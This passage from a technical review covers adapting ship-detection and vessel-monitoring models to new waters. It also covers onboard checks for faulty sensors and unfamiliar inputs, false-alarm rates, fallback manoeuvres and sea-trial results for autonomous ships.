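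The choice of images matters as much as their number. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* describes a movable camera about 100 m above a marina in Cyprus. Up to 90% of its footage showed the view from its parking position, so random sampling would have produced hundreds of similar images. The team instead worked out where the camera was pointing in each frame, added the weather, and used both to choose varied frames. They then searched these for small vessels near the horizon. This reduced 40,718 daylight frames to 220, which they labelled by hand.

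After fine-tuning on these images, the detector reached an AP of 94.8 at an overlap of 0.5, with a recall of 89.7%. There is no score from before fine-tuning, so the gain is unknown. The detector still sometimes missed vessels in extreme glare and larger vessels of kinds absent from the training images. The test also provides little evidence about seasonal changes. The frames date from August to early January, and the team kept each recording together when splitting the data but did not separate the months. Training on frames from August to November and testing on those from December would have shown whether the detector would work in winter.

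Žust and Kristan shortened labelling with a training method that turns rough labels into full outlines. Annotators drew simple rectangles and water edges in about one minute per image, instead of spending about 20 minutes outlining every region. Fine-tuning on Singapore images with rough labels raised the F1 score there from 75.8 to 90.7. About 5 points of this gain came from the training method, which reached 80.9 without any Singapore images, and about 10 came from the local data.

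The main risk of further training on local images is catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses abilities it learned earlier. The training adjusts the same internal numbers that stored those abilities, and nothing in the new data penalises this forgetting. A detector fine-tuned on tropical images could become worse in North Sea fog while its local score improves. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) notes that joint training on old and new data avoids this. Joint training requires the developer to keep the old images or obtain them from the supplier.

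Another option is to freeze the original network and train small additions to it, called adapters. In *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (2025), one team put adapters between the layers of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. Each adapter compresses 1,024 numbers to 128 and expands them again. It has about 260,000 weights, compared with roughly 300 million in the frozen network. Removing the adapters restores the original network exactly, but while they are in place the network can still get worse at what it did before, so the developer should repeat the old test after every update.

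### Adapting from unlabelled images

A ship can record thousands of images a day, but labelling them takes time. Researchers have therefore developed several methods for training models on local images without labels.

The simplest way to adapt a network to new waters is to change the appearance of the old images. Fourier domain adaptation copies broad patterns of brightness and colour from unlabelled local images onto labelled old ones, which are then used to train the network. When Žust and Kristan tried this for Singapore, the F1 score fell from 75.8 to 56.2 and recall from 67.0% to 41.5%. The method may have failed here because it changes colours and lighting but not the camera's height or the arrangement of the scene. Žust and Kristan could detect the drop only because they had labelled test images from Singapore.

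A second approach lets one network label images for another. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) describes the usual steps:

1. The developer trains a "student" network on the old labelled images and copies it to create a "teacher".
2. The teacher examines each new image, and the software keeps only detections above a set confidence.
3. The student trains on a blurred or recoloured version of the same image, with the teacher's detections as the right answers.
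4. The teacher's weights θ_T move slightly towards the student's weights θ_S, by the rule θ_T ← αθ_T + (1 − α)θ_S.

With α = 0.999, each update moves the teacher only 0.1% of the way towards the student, so one bad batch of images has little effect.

Žust and Kristan also tested a related method with labels on only 5% of the training images. Using the other 95% without labels raised the F1 score from 83.8 to 90.1, and from 69.5 to 87.5 in the danger zone close to the boat. But the unlabelled images came from the same collection as the labelled ones, and adapting to a new coast is harder because the teacher model makes more mistakes there.

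The winner of the 2026 thermal-image competition also trained on its own labels for the 381 test images. Kiefer and colleagues conclude that even modest amounts of unlabelled data can help when labelled images are scarce. However, developers cannot train a ship's system on images that its cameras have not yet recorded.

The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher misses wooden fishing boats, the student treats them as background, just as it would if human labels were missing. *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion for Positive-Unlabeled Marine Species* (2026) reports a problem of this kind with underwater animals. In a first experiment, the student found more animals but drew less precise rectangles around them. The developers kept their original detector because the teacher was not reliable enough.

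*Adapt, Label, Distill* (2026) reduces this risk by fine-tuning the teacher on a few local labels before it labels the rest. It treats low-confidence detections as uncertain, not as background. The teacher was SAM 3, a large pretrained model whose accuracy without fine-tuning varied widely between subjects. Fine-tuning the teacher on local labels also makes sense for ships, provided those labels include the vessels it tends to miss.

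A third method is meant to make features from old and new images indistinguishable. Song, Huo and colleagues (2025) used labelled computer-generated ship images and unlabelled real ones in *Domain Adaptation from Generated Multi-Weather Images for Unsupervised Maritime Object Classification*. One part of their system predicts which set an image came from, while the feature extractor is trained to make that prediction fail. At the same time, a classifier learns the ship types from the labelled images. They report better accuracy on real images, especially for rare ship types and weather. But if the old images come from a coast with mostly tankers and the new ones from a coast with mostly fishing boats, matching the two sets as a whole can give fishing boats features similar to those of tankers.

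Some methods keep adapting the model while it is in use, which is even riskier. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) tested one called Tent, which adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident. On everyday photographs with a succession of artificial defects, Tent's accuracy fell to 0% after the first three kinds, on both clean and damaged images. Adding a penalty for changing important weights greatly reduced the forgetting. A ship that runs an adapting model should also keep a fixed copy to compare it with and return to.

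### Scheduled retraining

In scheduled retraining, the developer collects recent data, removes known faults, adds a sample of older data and trains a new version. The new version should pass two tests, one on the latest conditions and one on a fixed set that includes rare conditions from older data, such as fog. It also needs any approval required for the update before it replaces the old version.

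The interval between updates should depend on how fast the model's measured error grows. If a predictor's average error starts at 28 m and grows by 4 m a month, it reaches a limit of 40 m after three months. If preparing and approving an update takes a month, work has to start after two months. Sudden changes, such as a closed channel or a new fuel, need to trigger updates outside this schedule because they can make a model out of date the next day.

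Retraining a traffic predictor needs no labelling, but the recorded positions can be false. Months of interference with satellite navigation would add impossible routes to the training data, so the position checks described earlier have to be done before retraining.

Engineers can keep two models of a ship's machinery, one retrained regularly and one that stays fitted to measurements taken with a clean hull and a recently overhauled engine. The retrained model detects sudden faults. A growing gap between their predictions reveals slow wear that retraining would hide. After an overhaul or a change of fuel, both models need new reference data, which engineers should collect only after checking that the machinery is in good condition.

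The gain from retraining depends on how much has changed. Replacing older datasets with LaRS raised a network's F1 score by about 13 points in the experiment described earlier, but a routine monthly update would probably bring a much smaller gain.

### Do large pretrained vision models reduce the problem?

Large vision models train on so many images that few scenes should be entirely new to them. DINOv3 was trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images. In the 2026 competition on LaRS, a team from Zagreb fine-tuned a network built on DINOv3 to outline water, sky and obstacles. Kiefer and colleagues scored the entries by panoptic quality, which measures how well a system finds and outlines objects on a scale from 0 to 100.

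| Network | All classes | Movable obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' standard network | 41.4 | 22.3 |
| Zagreb team, with DINOv3 | 53.5 | 37.7 |
| PanSR, a maritime specialist | 57.3 | 43.0 |

The DINOv3 entry beat PanSR at night, in rain and fog, in overexposed images and in scenes with strong reflections. This is good evidence that broad pretraining helps in difficult conditions. PanSR was still better overall, mainly because it detected more of the smallest obstacles. Another entry with DINOv3 scored only 48.3, so the rest of the design matters too.

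Large models are much less dependable without local labels. *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) used 100 specialised datasets, not specifically maritime, to test detectors that find objects from a written description. Most struggled to reach an average precision of 10 out of 100 without fine-tuning, although large-scale pretraining improved results after fine-tuning on a few examples.

Pretraining on suitable data can reduce the number of local labels needed, but maritime data is not always the better choice. In *MMUSV-Sim*, a lidar detector pretrained on simulated vessels reached an AP of 57.3 with only 20% of a real maritime dataset, compared with 55.1 when trained from scratch on all of it. For camera images from SeaShips, however, when only 1% of the labels were available, pretraining on simulated data gave an AP of 72.4, compared with 84.4 for pretraining on everyday photographs.

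Large models that combine images with language might also recognise hazards that a detector has no category for. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tests this with scenes from a research vessel in a sheltered harbour, including a flag that warns of divers below the surface. Because all the scenes come from that one vessel and harbour, the test cannot show how well the models would work on another coast.

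The LaRS results have a similar limit because the networks were trained and tested on the same dataset. A shipowner would learn more from an experiment that fine-tunes a large model and a specialist maritime model on images from one coast, then tests both on images from another coast taken at a different camera height. Until such results exist, a large pretrained model is a sensible starting point for local fine-tuning, but the operator still needs labelled images from the new waters to check it.

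## Onboard checks for bad data and unfamiliar situations

Without labelled data, a ship can't measure its models' error rates during a voyage. Its software can only look for indirect signs of trouble, such as a reading that a working sensor would not produce, an image with too little contrast or an input unlike the training data. The checks range from one line of code to a second neural network, and all of them sometimes raise false alarms.

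### Limits, timestamps and frozen values

The simplest checks compare a reading with fixed limits or with the readings just before it. Oceanographers routinely run them on data from instruments at sea. *QC Flags*, from GCOOS, a network that publishes measurements from the Gulf of Mexico, lists eight tests. The table applies them to a ship, using invented failures as examples.

| Test | What it checks | A failure aboard |
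|---|---|---|
| Timing or gap | The reading arrives on time | No radar picture for 4 seconds |
| Syntax | The message has the right form | A GNSS message stops halfway |
| Location | The position is possible | The ship appears 3 km inland |
| Gross range | The value is within fixed limits | A wind sensor reports 900 knots |
| Climatology | The value suits the place and season | Seawater at 29 °C in the Baltic in January |
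| Spike | No single reading stands far from its neighbours | The depth goes from 42 m to 3 m and back |
| Rate of change | The value changes no faster than expected | Cooling water drops from 80 °C to 20 °C in a second |
| Flat line | The value keeps varying | The wind stays at exactly 12.4 knots for ten minutes |

NOAA requires several tests in one of its manuals for ocean data, including location, range and climatology tests, and strongly recommends tests for spikes, rate of change and flat lines. On a ship, the flat-line test deserves the same priority as the required tests, because a sensor stuck on one value can pass the other seven tests if its readings keep arriving with new timestamps.

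The number of repeated readings that should count as a freeze depends on how often a healthy sensor repeats itself. Suppose a sensor sends one reading a second, and each has a 50% chance of equalling the one before. A limit of 10 repeats in a row causes a false alarm about every 34 minutes, while a limit of 20 causes one about every 24 days but delays detection of a real freeze by another 10 seconds. A temperature rounded to whole degrees may repeat 99% of the time, and a limit of 20 would then cause a false alarm after about 22 seconds on average. For a camera, two identical frames in a row are strong evidence of a freeze, because sensor noise normally changes at least a few pixels.

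A timestamp check calculates a reading's age by subtracting its timestamp from the time on the ship's clock. This works only if the sensor's clock and the ship's clock agree. If the radar's clock is 5 seconds ahead, a picture that is 7 seconds old appears to be 2 seconds old. It helps to number the messages and record when each one arrives. A missing number then reveals a lost message even if the clocks disagree.

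Software should flag a reading that fails a check instead of deleting it. If the oil pressure reading falls from 4 bar to 1 bar in two seconds, the sensor may have failed, but a burst pipe would produce the same reading. NOAA likewise flags data during quality control and combines automatic checks with human review.

These tests do not catch a value that is wrong but plausible. A GNSS position that drifts slowly passes all eight, so a ship also needs the comparisons between GNSS, AIS and radar described earlier.

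### Blur, blockage and low contrast

A common blur test measures how abruptly brightness changes from pixel to pixel. For each pixel, the software multiplies the brightness by four and subtracts the brightness of the four neighbours. The variance of the results over the image is the score. A sharp edge between brightness 50 and 200 gives values of −150 and 150. If blur spreads the same edge evenly over ten pixels, the values are −15 and 15 at the ends of the slope and zero in between, so the edge contributes about 1% as much variance. An empty grey sea also has few edges, so a low score does not prove that the camera is out of focus.

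Contrast tests have the same problem. The software can compare the brightest and darkest parts of the image, but fog, a film of salt and an overcast sky over calm water all reduce the difference between them. Checking the contrast of a fixed part of the ship helps to separate these causes. By the formula in the section on haze, in fog with 500 m visibility, a mast 50 m from the camera keeps 68% of its contrast, while a boat 1,000 m away keeps 0.04%. A clear mast in front of a blank horizon therefore suggests fog, and a faint mast suggests a dirty lens.

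Software can find a blocked part of a camera's view by measuring how much each pixel varies over a minute or so. As the ship pitches, the horizon and waves move through most of the image, but a smear stays in one place. The software has to ignore the ship's own structure, which also stays still, and the test works poorly when the sea is flat calm.

Choosing the limits is hard. Image-quality measures can mislead; Feng and colleagues found that a standard haze score overstated how clear a dehazed image was. A developer can instead blur, dim or cover labelled images in steps, run the detector on them, and set each limit where recall falls below what the ship needs. The artificial patches that Costa de Oliveira and colleagues drew over ships would suit this test.

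### Predicting what a sensor should read

A learned model can catch a wrong reading that lies within every fixed limit. It predicts what one sensor should read from the other sensors, and the software examines the difference, or residual:

r = x − x̂,

where x is the reading and x̂ is the prediction. Dividing r by σ, its standard deviation in healthy operation, gives a score z = r/σ that works for any unit.

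Suppose a model uses engine load, pump speed and sea temperature to predict that the cooling water should be at 74 °C, with σ = 1.5 °C. The thermometer reads 80 °C. That is within the engine's normal range of 70 °C to 85 °C, but the residual is 6 °C, so z is 4, which exceeds the common limit of 3 and triggers an alarm. The alarm shows only that the reading differs from the prediction, and the cause may be a faulty thermometer, a clogged cooler or an error in one of the model's inputs.

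The better the model predicts, the smaller the faults this method can find. *Car Sensors Health Monitoring by Verification Based on Autoencoder and Random Forest* (2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild them. The autoencoder rebuilds the readings of 20 closely related car sensors, and each sensor's health is graded by the difference between its actual and rebuilt readings. For the throttle position sensor, the model explained 88.3% of the variance, so the standard deviation of the residual is √(1 − 0.883), or about 0.34 of the sensor's own standard deviation. With a limit of z = 3, a fault has to shift the reading by about one standard deviation of the healthy signal to reach the limit, and smaller faults will often go unnoticed.

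Brandsæter (2020), in *Data-driven methods for multiple sensor streams, with applications in the maritime industry*, predicted sensor readings for ship machinery without a neural network. The software stores many sets of readings from healthy operation. It compares the current set with all of them and averages the stored sets, giving the most similar ones the most weight. This average contains a predicted reading for every sensor.

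One weakness of this method is spillover, in which a faulty sensor makes healthy ones look faulty. In a simplified example, the software has stored two states: exhaust at 300 °C and cooling water at 70 °C at low load, and exhaust at 380 °C and cooling water at 80 °C at high load. The engine is running at low load, but a faulty exhaust sensor reads 380 °C. After scaling both temperatures by their ranges, the software finds that the readings of 380 °C and 70 °C are equally far from the two stored states, so it predicts the midpoint, 340 °C and 75 °C. The exhaust residual is 40 °C, half the true error, and the healthy water sensor has a residual of −5 °C. In a comparison that Brandsæter cites, this method was the quickest of three to raise an alarm but the most prone to spillover.

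Changes in engine speed also cause false alarms. When an engine speeds up, its load rises at once but its temperatures take minutes to follow, so a model trained only on steady running will predict the wrong temperature. The stored readings need to include such changes, or the software needs to suspend the check until the engine settles.

### Recognising unfamiliar images and situations

Residuals suit a few dozen sensor values, but an image has millions of pixels, and no model can predict what each one should be. Engineers instead test whether the whole input resembles the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a study of cameras that find runways for landing aircraft, distinguishes this test from two others that people often confuse with it. One checks whether conditions are within the operational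 design domain (ODD), and the other checks whether the model is likely to be wrong. At sea, fog thicker than the design limit would be outside the ODD. A type of vessel missing from the training images would be an out-of-distribution (OOD) input even in clear weather. A detector may also miss an ordinary fishing boat on a clear day, when neither problem is present.

Most methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs look for one of four signs: low confidence, unusual features, poor reconstruction of the input or disagreement between models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, describes many methods of each kind. All four kinds can miss an input on which the model is confident but wrong.

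The confidence method raises an alarm when the model's highest probability is low. A classifier usually turns its raw scores s into probabilities by

p_i = exp(s_i)/Σ_j exp(s_j).

Suppose a network is trained to recognise only merchant ships, fishing boats and buoys, and gives a drifting container scores of 6, 2 and 1 for those classes. The formula turns these scores into 98% confidence that the container is a merchant ship, because the probabilities compare only those three classes. If a detector misses the container, it draws no rectangle, so there is no confidence score to check. Zang and colleagues also found, for radar, that confidence stayed high while performance fell.

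Feature distance uses the numbers that a network computes inside itself before it gives an answer. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where z is here the list of features for the new image, μ is their average in training, and Σ describes how they vary together. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1. If one is two above and the other two below, D is about 8.9, although each feature alone is no more unusual than before. The method fails when the network has learned to ignore the difference that matters. If a half-sunken container produces the same features as empty water, D stays small while the detector reports a clear sea. Hodge and colleagues similarly warn that objects with different meanings may share the same texture or shape.

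An autoencoder trained on familiar images should rebuild them well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error can indicate an unfamiliar image. But a small object hardly affects the average error of a large image. Suppose the autoencoder usually misses each pixel's brightness by about 5 steps, a mean squared error of 25. It then erases an unfamiliar boat of 10 × 10 pixels, missing each of the boat's pixels by 100 steps. In an image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, the boat adds only about 0.5 to the mean squared error. Checking small patches separately would help, but it creates many more chances for a false alarm. An autoencoder may also rebuild an unfamiliar object well, leaving no large error to detect.

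Measuring ensemble disagreement requires several networks, often about five, trained from different starting values. If they give an object probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of being a vessel, the spread is a warning. But networks trained on the same images share the same gaps. If they have all learned to treat a wake as proof of a boat, they will agree that a streak of foam is a boat. Five networks also need about five times the computing power of one. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles too approximate for most safety-critical use during operation, but suitable for testing before release.

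Even perfect OOD detection would miss some errors and flag some correct outputs, because models can fail on familiar inputs and handle unfamiliar ones correctly. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and that a model makes a serious error on 30% of these and on 2% of the other 900, for a total of 30 + 18 = 48 errors. An OOD check that flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar images would catch 30 of the errors and miss 18. The other 70 images it flags would be ones that the model handled correctly.

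Software can look for some of these errors in the model's output instead. Dario and colleagues mention a monitor that flags detected objects with an abnormal size or position, labels that flip between classes, and objects that suddenly disappear. On a ship, such a monitor could flag a tanker that becomes a buoy in the next frame, but not a boat that the detector never found.

### What OOD detection adds to a safety argument

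Before a safety-critical system goes into service, its developer usually writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument depends on assumptions about the conditions the system will meet. According to Hodge and colleagues, OOD detection can support the safety case at several stages. During development, it can reveal gaps in the training data or regions where the model has learned badly. During operation, it can show that an assumption no longer holds, so that the system can respond and the developer can revise the safety case.

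For an onboard check to count as evidence, the developer has to state a measurable requirement. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate instead of asking for a "robust" detector. They also note that few papers report how long a check takes to run, and even fewer report the longest time it could take. The longest time matters on a ship because a check that usually takes 0.1 seconds but sometimes takes 10 may give its warning too late.

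The review also criticises studies that treat "in distribution" as another word for safe. A system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause a serious accident in the remaining 1%. Conversely, an unfamiliar input may be harmless. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings that enters one with a black ceiling. The colour doesn't matter for avoiding obstacles, but a general OOD detector may raise an alarm. An unusual sunset could cause the same kind of false alarm at sea.

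Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data are the hardest to recognise as unfamiliar, and they may also be the most dangerous. A detector trained without images of kayaks will probably respond more unusually to a blank image than to a kayak that looks like a small wave. An OOD check that works well on blank or badly damaged images may therefore add little to the part of the safety case that covers small craft. The tests should include unfamiliar objects that look like familiar ones.

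### ODDIT and the prediction of abnormal vessel states

OOD detection can use a vessel's motion as well as its camera images. *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) presents ODDIT, a system meant to warn of an abnormal state before the vessel reaches it. ODDIT uses a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside a real system and receives its data. The twin consists of two learned models, both trained only on normal voyages.

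The first is a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences. It takes the vessel's motion and control settings for the last 60 seconds and predicts its motion for the next 60. The motion data include forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, and for some vessels also roll and pitch. An autoencoder then tries to rebuild each predicted state. If S is a predicted state and Y the rebuilt version, the error is essentially the distance between them:

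RE = √[Σ(S − Y)²].

ODDIT raises an alarm when the autoencoder's reconstruction error (RE) exceeds its training average by more than three standard deviations. The training data doesn't need labels, but it must cover normal operation well, because the autoencoder treats anything else as abnormal.

Isaku and colleagues tested ODDIT on five simulated vessels: a 160 m cargo ship (Mariner), a 175 m container ship (Container), a small uncrewed surface boat (Otter) and two underwater vehicles (Remus 100 and NPS AUV). They disturbed each test run for two minutes by adding random errors to the vessel's measured position, turning the rudder to 40–50° instead of the usual 10–30°, or increasing the current from 0.5 to 0.65 m/s.

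One of their two scores, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment gets a higher error than a randomly chosen normal one. It reached 99% or more for several vessels. The second score, which is more useful to a crew, is the share of normal moments that cause no alarm when the threshold is set so that ODDIT detects 95% of abnormal moments. The table gives the second score, with its range over the noise levels or normal rudder angles that the team tested.

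| Vessel | Position errors | Extreme rudder angle | Stronger current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariner | 83.4–92.0% | 64.7–98.8% | – |
| Container | – | 68.4–89.2% | – |
| Remus 100 | 96.8–99.3% | 71.2–98.2% | 99.7% |
| NPS AUV | 93.8–98.6% | – | 99.99% |
| Otter | 95.8–98.1% | – | 99.95% |

The two large ships had the weakest results. When Mariner's normal manoeuvre used a 30° rudder angle, ODDIT raised false alarms in about 35% of normal moments, probably because a hard but normal turn looks much like a rudder fault. Larger faults were sometimes harder to detect. For Remus 100, the score fell from 97.0% with the rudder at 40° to 64.7% at 50°.

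The autoencoder also did not always improve on simpler methods. Isaku and colleagues replaced it with two direct measures of the difference between the predicted and true states. For Remus 100, one measure did slightly better than the autoencoder with position errors, and the other did better with rudder faults. With the stronger current, ODDIT and one of the simpler measures performed about equally on all three vessels.

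ODDIT detected the increase in current almost perfectly because the training voyages had an almost constant current. The increase was only 0.15 m/s, or about 0.3 knots, which a ship in tidal waters may meet several times a day, so many of these correct detections would be nuisance alarms on a real ship. Training on a wide range of currents would prevent these alarms but would probably also make dangerous changes harder to detect.

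All the data came from simulation, so the tests included no real waves, sensor faults or crew behaviour. The threshold for the second score was also chosen using knowledge of the test disturbances, whereas a ship's threshold has to be set in advance. The results do not show how many seconds of warning ODDIT gives. ODDIT can react to random position errors, at least, only after bad readings have arrived, because these errors give no sign before they begin. The study is good evidence that the method can separate large disturbances from a narrow range of normal motion in a simulator. A useful next test would be to run ODDIT on a real ship for several months and count its alarms.

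### Why most alarms can be false

Even a check with excellent scores can produce mostly false alarms, because abnormal moments are rare. Suppose a check runs once a second, detects 95% of abnormal seconds and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. One second in 1,000 is truly abnormal. An hour has 3,600 seconds, of which on average 3.6 are abnormal and 3,596.4 normal. The check then gives

3.6 × 0.95 ≈ 3.4 correct alarms and 3,596.4 × 0.01 ≈ 36 false alarms.

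Only 3.4 of about 39.4 alarms, or about 9%, are right. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%.

ODDIT's weakest result for Mariner would mean about 1,270 false alarms an hour at one check a second. *Foundation models on the bridge* describes a camera monitor that caught every anomaly in a small test, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If that rate held, checking one image a second would raise about 144 false alarms an hour.

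Crews soon stop trusting a system that raises too many false alarms. Hodge and colleagues warn of this effect and add that too many false alarms can also make an autonomous system too slow to be useful. A detector with an AUROC of 99% can still have either problem, because AUROC does not account for how rare abnormal moments are.

The average of 3.6 abnormal seconds an hour could come from a single two-minute fault every 33 hours. Over those 33 hours, the check would raise about 1,200 false alarms, scattered through the voyage if they are independent. The fault would produce about 114 alarms within two minutes, so software that considers several seconds together can distinguish it from the false alarms.

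### Smoothing alarms and the cost in delay

The simplest form of smoothing is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. At one check a second, that happens about once every 12 days, compared with 36 single false alarms an hour. Waiting for three alarms delays the warning by at least three seconds, in which a ship at 20 knots travels about 31 m. The check has an 86% chance (0.95³) of flagging a fault in each of its first three seconds, and if it misses one, the warning comes later.

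However, false alarms are rarely independent, because glare or a patch of spray may last many seconds. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the 36 false alarms an hour come in about seven episodes averaging five seconds each, and nearly five of the seven last long enough to pass the three-second test. A developer therefore needs to measure how long false alarms last on recorded voyages, as well as how often they occur.

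A running average gives a smoother signal. For example, the software may calculate

m_t = 0.9·m_(t−1) + 0.1·e_t,

where e_t is the latest error score. If a fault raises the score from 0 to 1 and the alarm limit is 0.6, the average takes nine seconds to reach it. A ship at 20 knots covers about 93 m in that time, and the gap to an oncoming ship at the same speed closes by about 185 m.

Brandsæter's method applies a sequential probability ratio test to the residuals, which adds up the evidence from successive readings. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, the software adds z − 0.5 to a running total after each reading, where z is the residual in standard deviations. In healthy operation the total tends to fall, and the test restarts when it reaches a lower limit. During a fault of this size, the total rises by an average of 0.5 per reading. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a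 false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss in each test, the alarm sounds when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.001) ≈ 6.9, which takes about 14 readings. A limit of three standard deviations on single readings would take about 44 readings on average to detect the same fault. The calculation assumes that the residuals are independent, so slow fluctuations in the engine would cause extra false alarms.

A second kind of check can confirm an alarm without this delay. If an independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance that something is wrong rises from 9% to about 90%. Two tests of the same camera image are unlikely to be independent, since the same glare can affect both. A camera test and a comparison with radar are closer to independent.

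### Distrusting a sensor or slowing down

The response to an alarm should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm the response would do if the alarm were false. Giving a camera less weight for a few seconds does little harm if the radar is working well. Stopping a large ship in a busy channel may endanger other vessels, so it should require stronger evidence or a more immediate danger.

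If a check finds one bad sensor, the fusion software can assign it a larger error and a lower recall, as in the earlier fog examples, or ignore it. Before ignoring a sensor, the software should allow for spillover, because the sensor with the alarm may not be the faulty one.

If the sensors still work but have a shorter range, the ship can slow down until it can stop within the distance at which it reliably detects obstacles. Shyshova, Jiang and Söffker (2025), in *Real-Time Controlled Safety Metric for Use in Autonomous Systems of Safety Relevance*, simulated this for a 110 m cargo vessel on a 1 km stretch of canal. They estimated how the probability of detecting an object falls with distance for a camera, lidar and radar, combined the three curves, and used the distance at which the combined probability was still 90% as the reliable detection distance.

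| Weather | Distance with 90% detection | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 452 m | 6.36 m/s |
| Rain | 270 m | 5.86 m/s |
| Fog | 221 m | 5.14 m/s |

The vessel needs time to slow down after the weather changes. In the simulation, it travelled 36 m into the rain and 83 m into the fog before it reached the new speed, so it did not meet the 90% requirement over that distance. Shyshova and colleagues suggest using weather warnings to slow down earlier.

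The distances are less certain than they appear in the table. The team took the detection data from graphs in earlier publications instead of measuring it on this vessel. They also combined the sensors' detection probabilities as though the sensors failed independently, so three sensors with a 70% chance of detection each reach a combined 97%. Fog weakens the camera and the lidar together, so the real figure may be lower. Even at 90%, the system misses one object in ten at that distance, although it may find the object as the ship gets closer.

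Any delay before braking also reduces the safe speed. If the vessel needs the full 221 m to stop from 5.14 m/s, its average deceleration is about 0.06 m/s². If braking starts 20 seconds after detection, the vessel has to satisfy

20v + v²/(2 × 0.06) ≤ 221,

which limits it to about 4.1 m/s. Slowing down with the visibility is a sound principle, but the speed limit has to include the time that smoothing, computing and any human decision take.

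### Calling a human and entering a fallback state

A 20-second delay is realistic when a human has to take over. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels that suggest a takeover takes more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. Surveys suggest that on conventional merchant ships it can take minutes to reach the controls and understand what is happening. At 10 knots, a ship travels about 100 m in 20 seconds and more than 900 m in three minutes. Another study cited in the paper found that operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, so frequent false alarms could also delay help for a second ship that needs it.

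An alarm should therefore show the operator which check failed, when it failed and what the ship is doing about it. "Camera contrast low, radar normal, slowing to 6 knots" is more useful than "AI anomaly". The ship also has to stay safe until somebody takes control, so designers define fallback states, such as holding position, stopping or moving slowly towards open water. The ship enters a fallback state when it cannot stay within its operational envelope, which describes what the whole ship can and cannot do. The approval rules for autonomous ships also cover this situation.

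*Foundation models on the bridge* describes Semantic Lookout, a system that chooses a short manoeuvre for the time between an alarm and the human takeover. It marks the water in a camera image and draws several possible paths on it. A model that handles both images and language then picks one path or has the vessel hold position. The operator can override it at once with a joystick. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds retained most of the scene understanding of slower ones. The system also kept the vessel farther from fires than methods that used only the geometry of the scene. A single run on a real vessel in a harbour showed that the whole chain could work, from alarm to human control, but not how often it would fail.

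Ten seconds is too long in some emergencies, so another approach does the slow reasoning in advance. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, developed a system named FORTRESS that works in three steps:

1. During normal operation, a model that combines images with language looks for places where the robot could go in an emergency, such as an empty roof for a drone. The software stores their positions.
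2. A language model lists possible dangers, such as people nearby or high temperature. A second model turns these dangers and descriptions of known safe scenes into lists of numbers. The software then sets a threshold for each danger, so that it flags a new scene that is closer to the danger than nearly all the safe scenes are.
3. When a separate monitor raises an alarm, the software plans a path to a stored position that avoids obstacles and flagged areas.

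On the drone's computer, FORTRESS took about 6 seconds to find possible destinations and 4 to 16 seconds to list dangers, depending on the model. After an alarm, the safety check took about 0.01 seconds and the path planning 1.3 seconds. FORTRESS does not raise the alarm itself, so it would respond to every false alarm from whatever monitor the ship used.

Its test for boats used only written descriptions of safe and dangerous scenes. The best version had a balanced accuracy of 97%, which is the average of its accuracy on safe scenes and on dangerous ones. Asking large language models directly whether a scene was safe gave 76% to 83%. The score depended heavily on which model turned the text into numbers. The model that scored 97% for boats scored only 73% for a walking robot in a room under construction. Another scored 72% for boats and 90% for the robot. A developer would have to choose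 the model before the final test, since picking the best result afterwards makes the system look more reliable than it is.

The physical tests used a drone and the walking robot, not a boat. Ganai and colleagues leave moving obstacles and disturbances such as wind to future work, and both matter at sea. A drone can land on a roof and stay there, but a ship that stops its engines drifts with the wind and current. A stretch of water that was empty when the software stored it as a fallback position may have a ferry in it a minute later, so the ship has to check it again before turning towards it.

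## Sea trials and the rules for approving learned systems

Most of the results so far come from image collections, simulators and short recordings. A shipowner also needs to know how a learned system performs over whole voyages, and the government whose flag the ship flies has to decide what evidence is enough to approve it. The international code for autonomous ships leaves the parties in each case to set nearly all the figures for that decision.

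### Trials on working ships

Orca AI sells a system that uses cameras and machine vision to help watchkeepers notice other vessels. Lloyd's Register, a British classification society, tested it on an 828-nautical-mile voyage in the Mediterranean. According to MarineLink's *AI at Sea*, the system had no downtime and achieved a precision of 94% and a recall of 98.6% across 739 targets, including small craft and craft with weak radar echoes.

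If all 739 targets were real vessels, the system found about 729 and missed about 10. At 94% precision, it also made about 47 false reports, or one every 18 miles. At 12 knots that is one every hour and a half, which a watchkeeper could probably tolerate. With only 10 misses, the true miss rate in the same conditions could be between about 0.6% and 2.5%.

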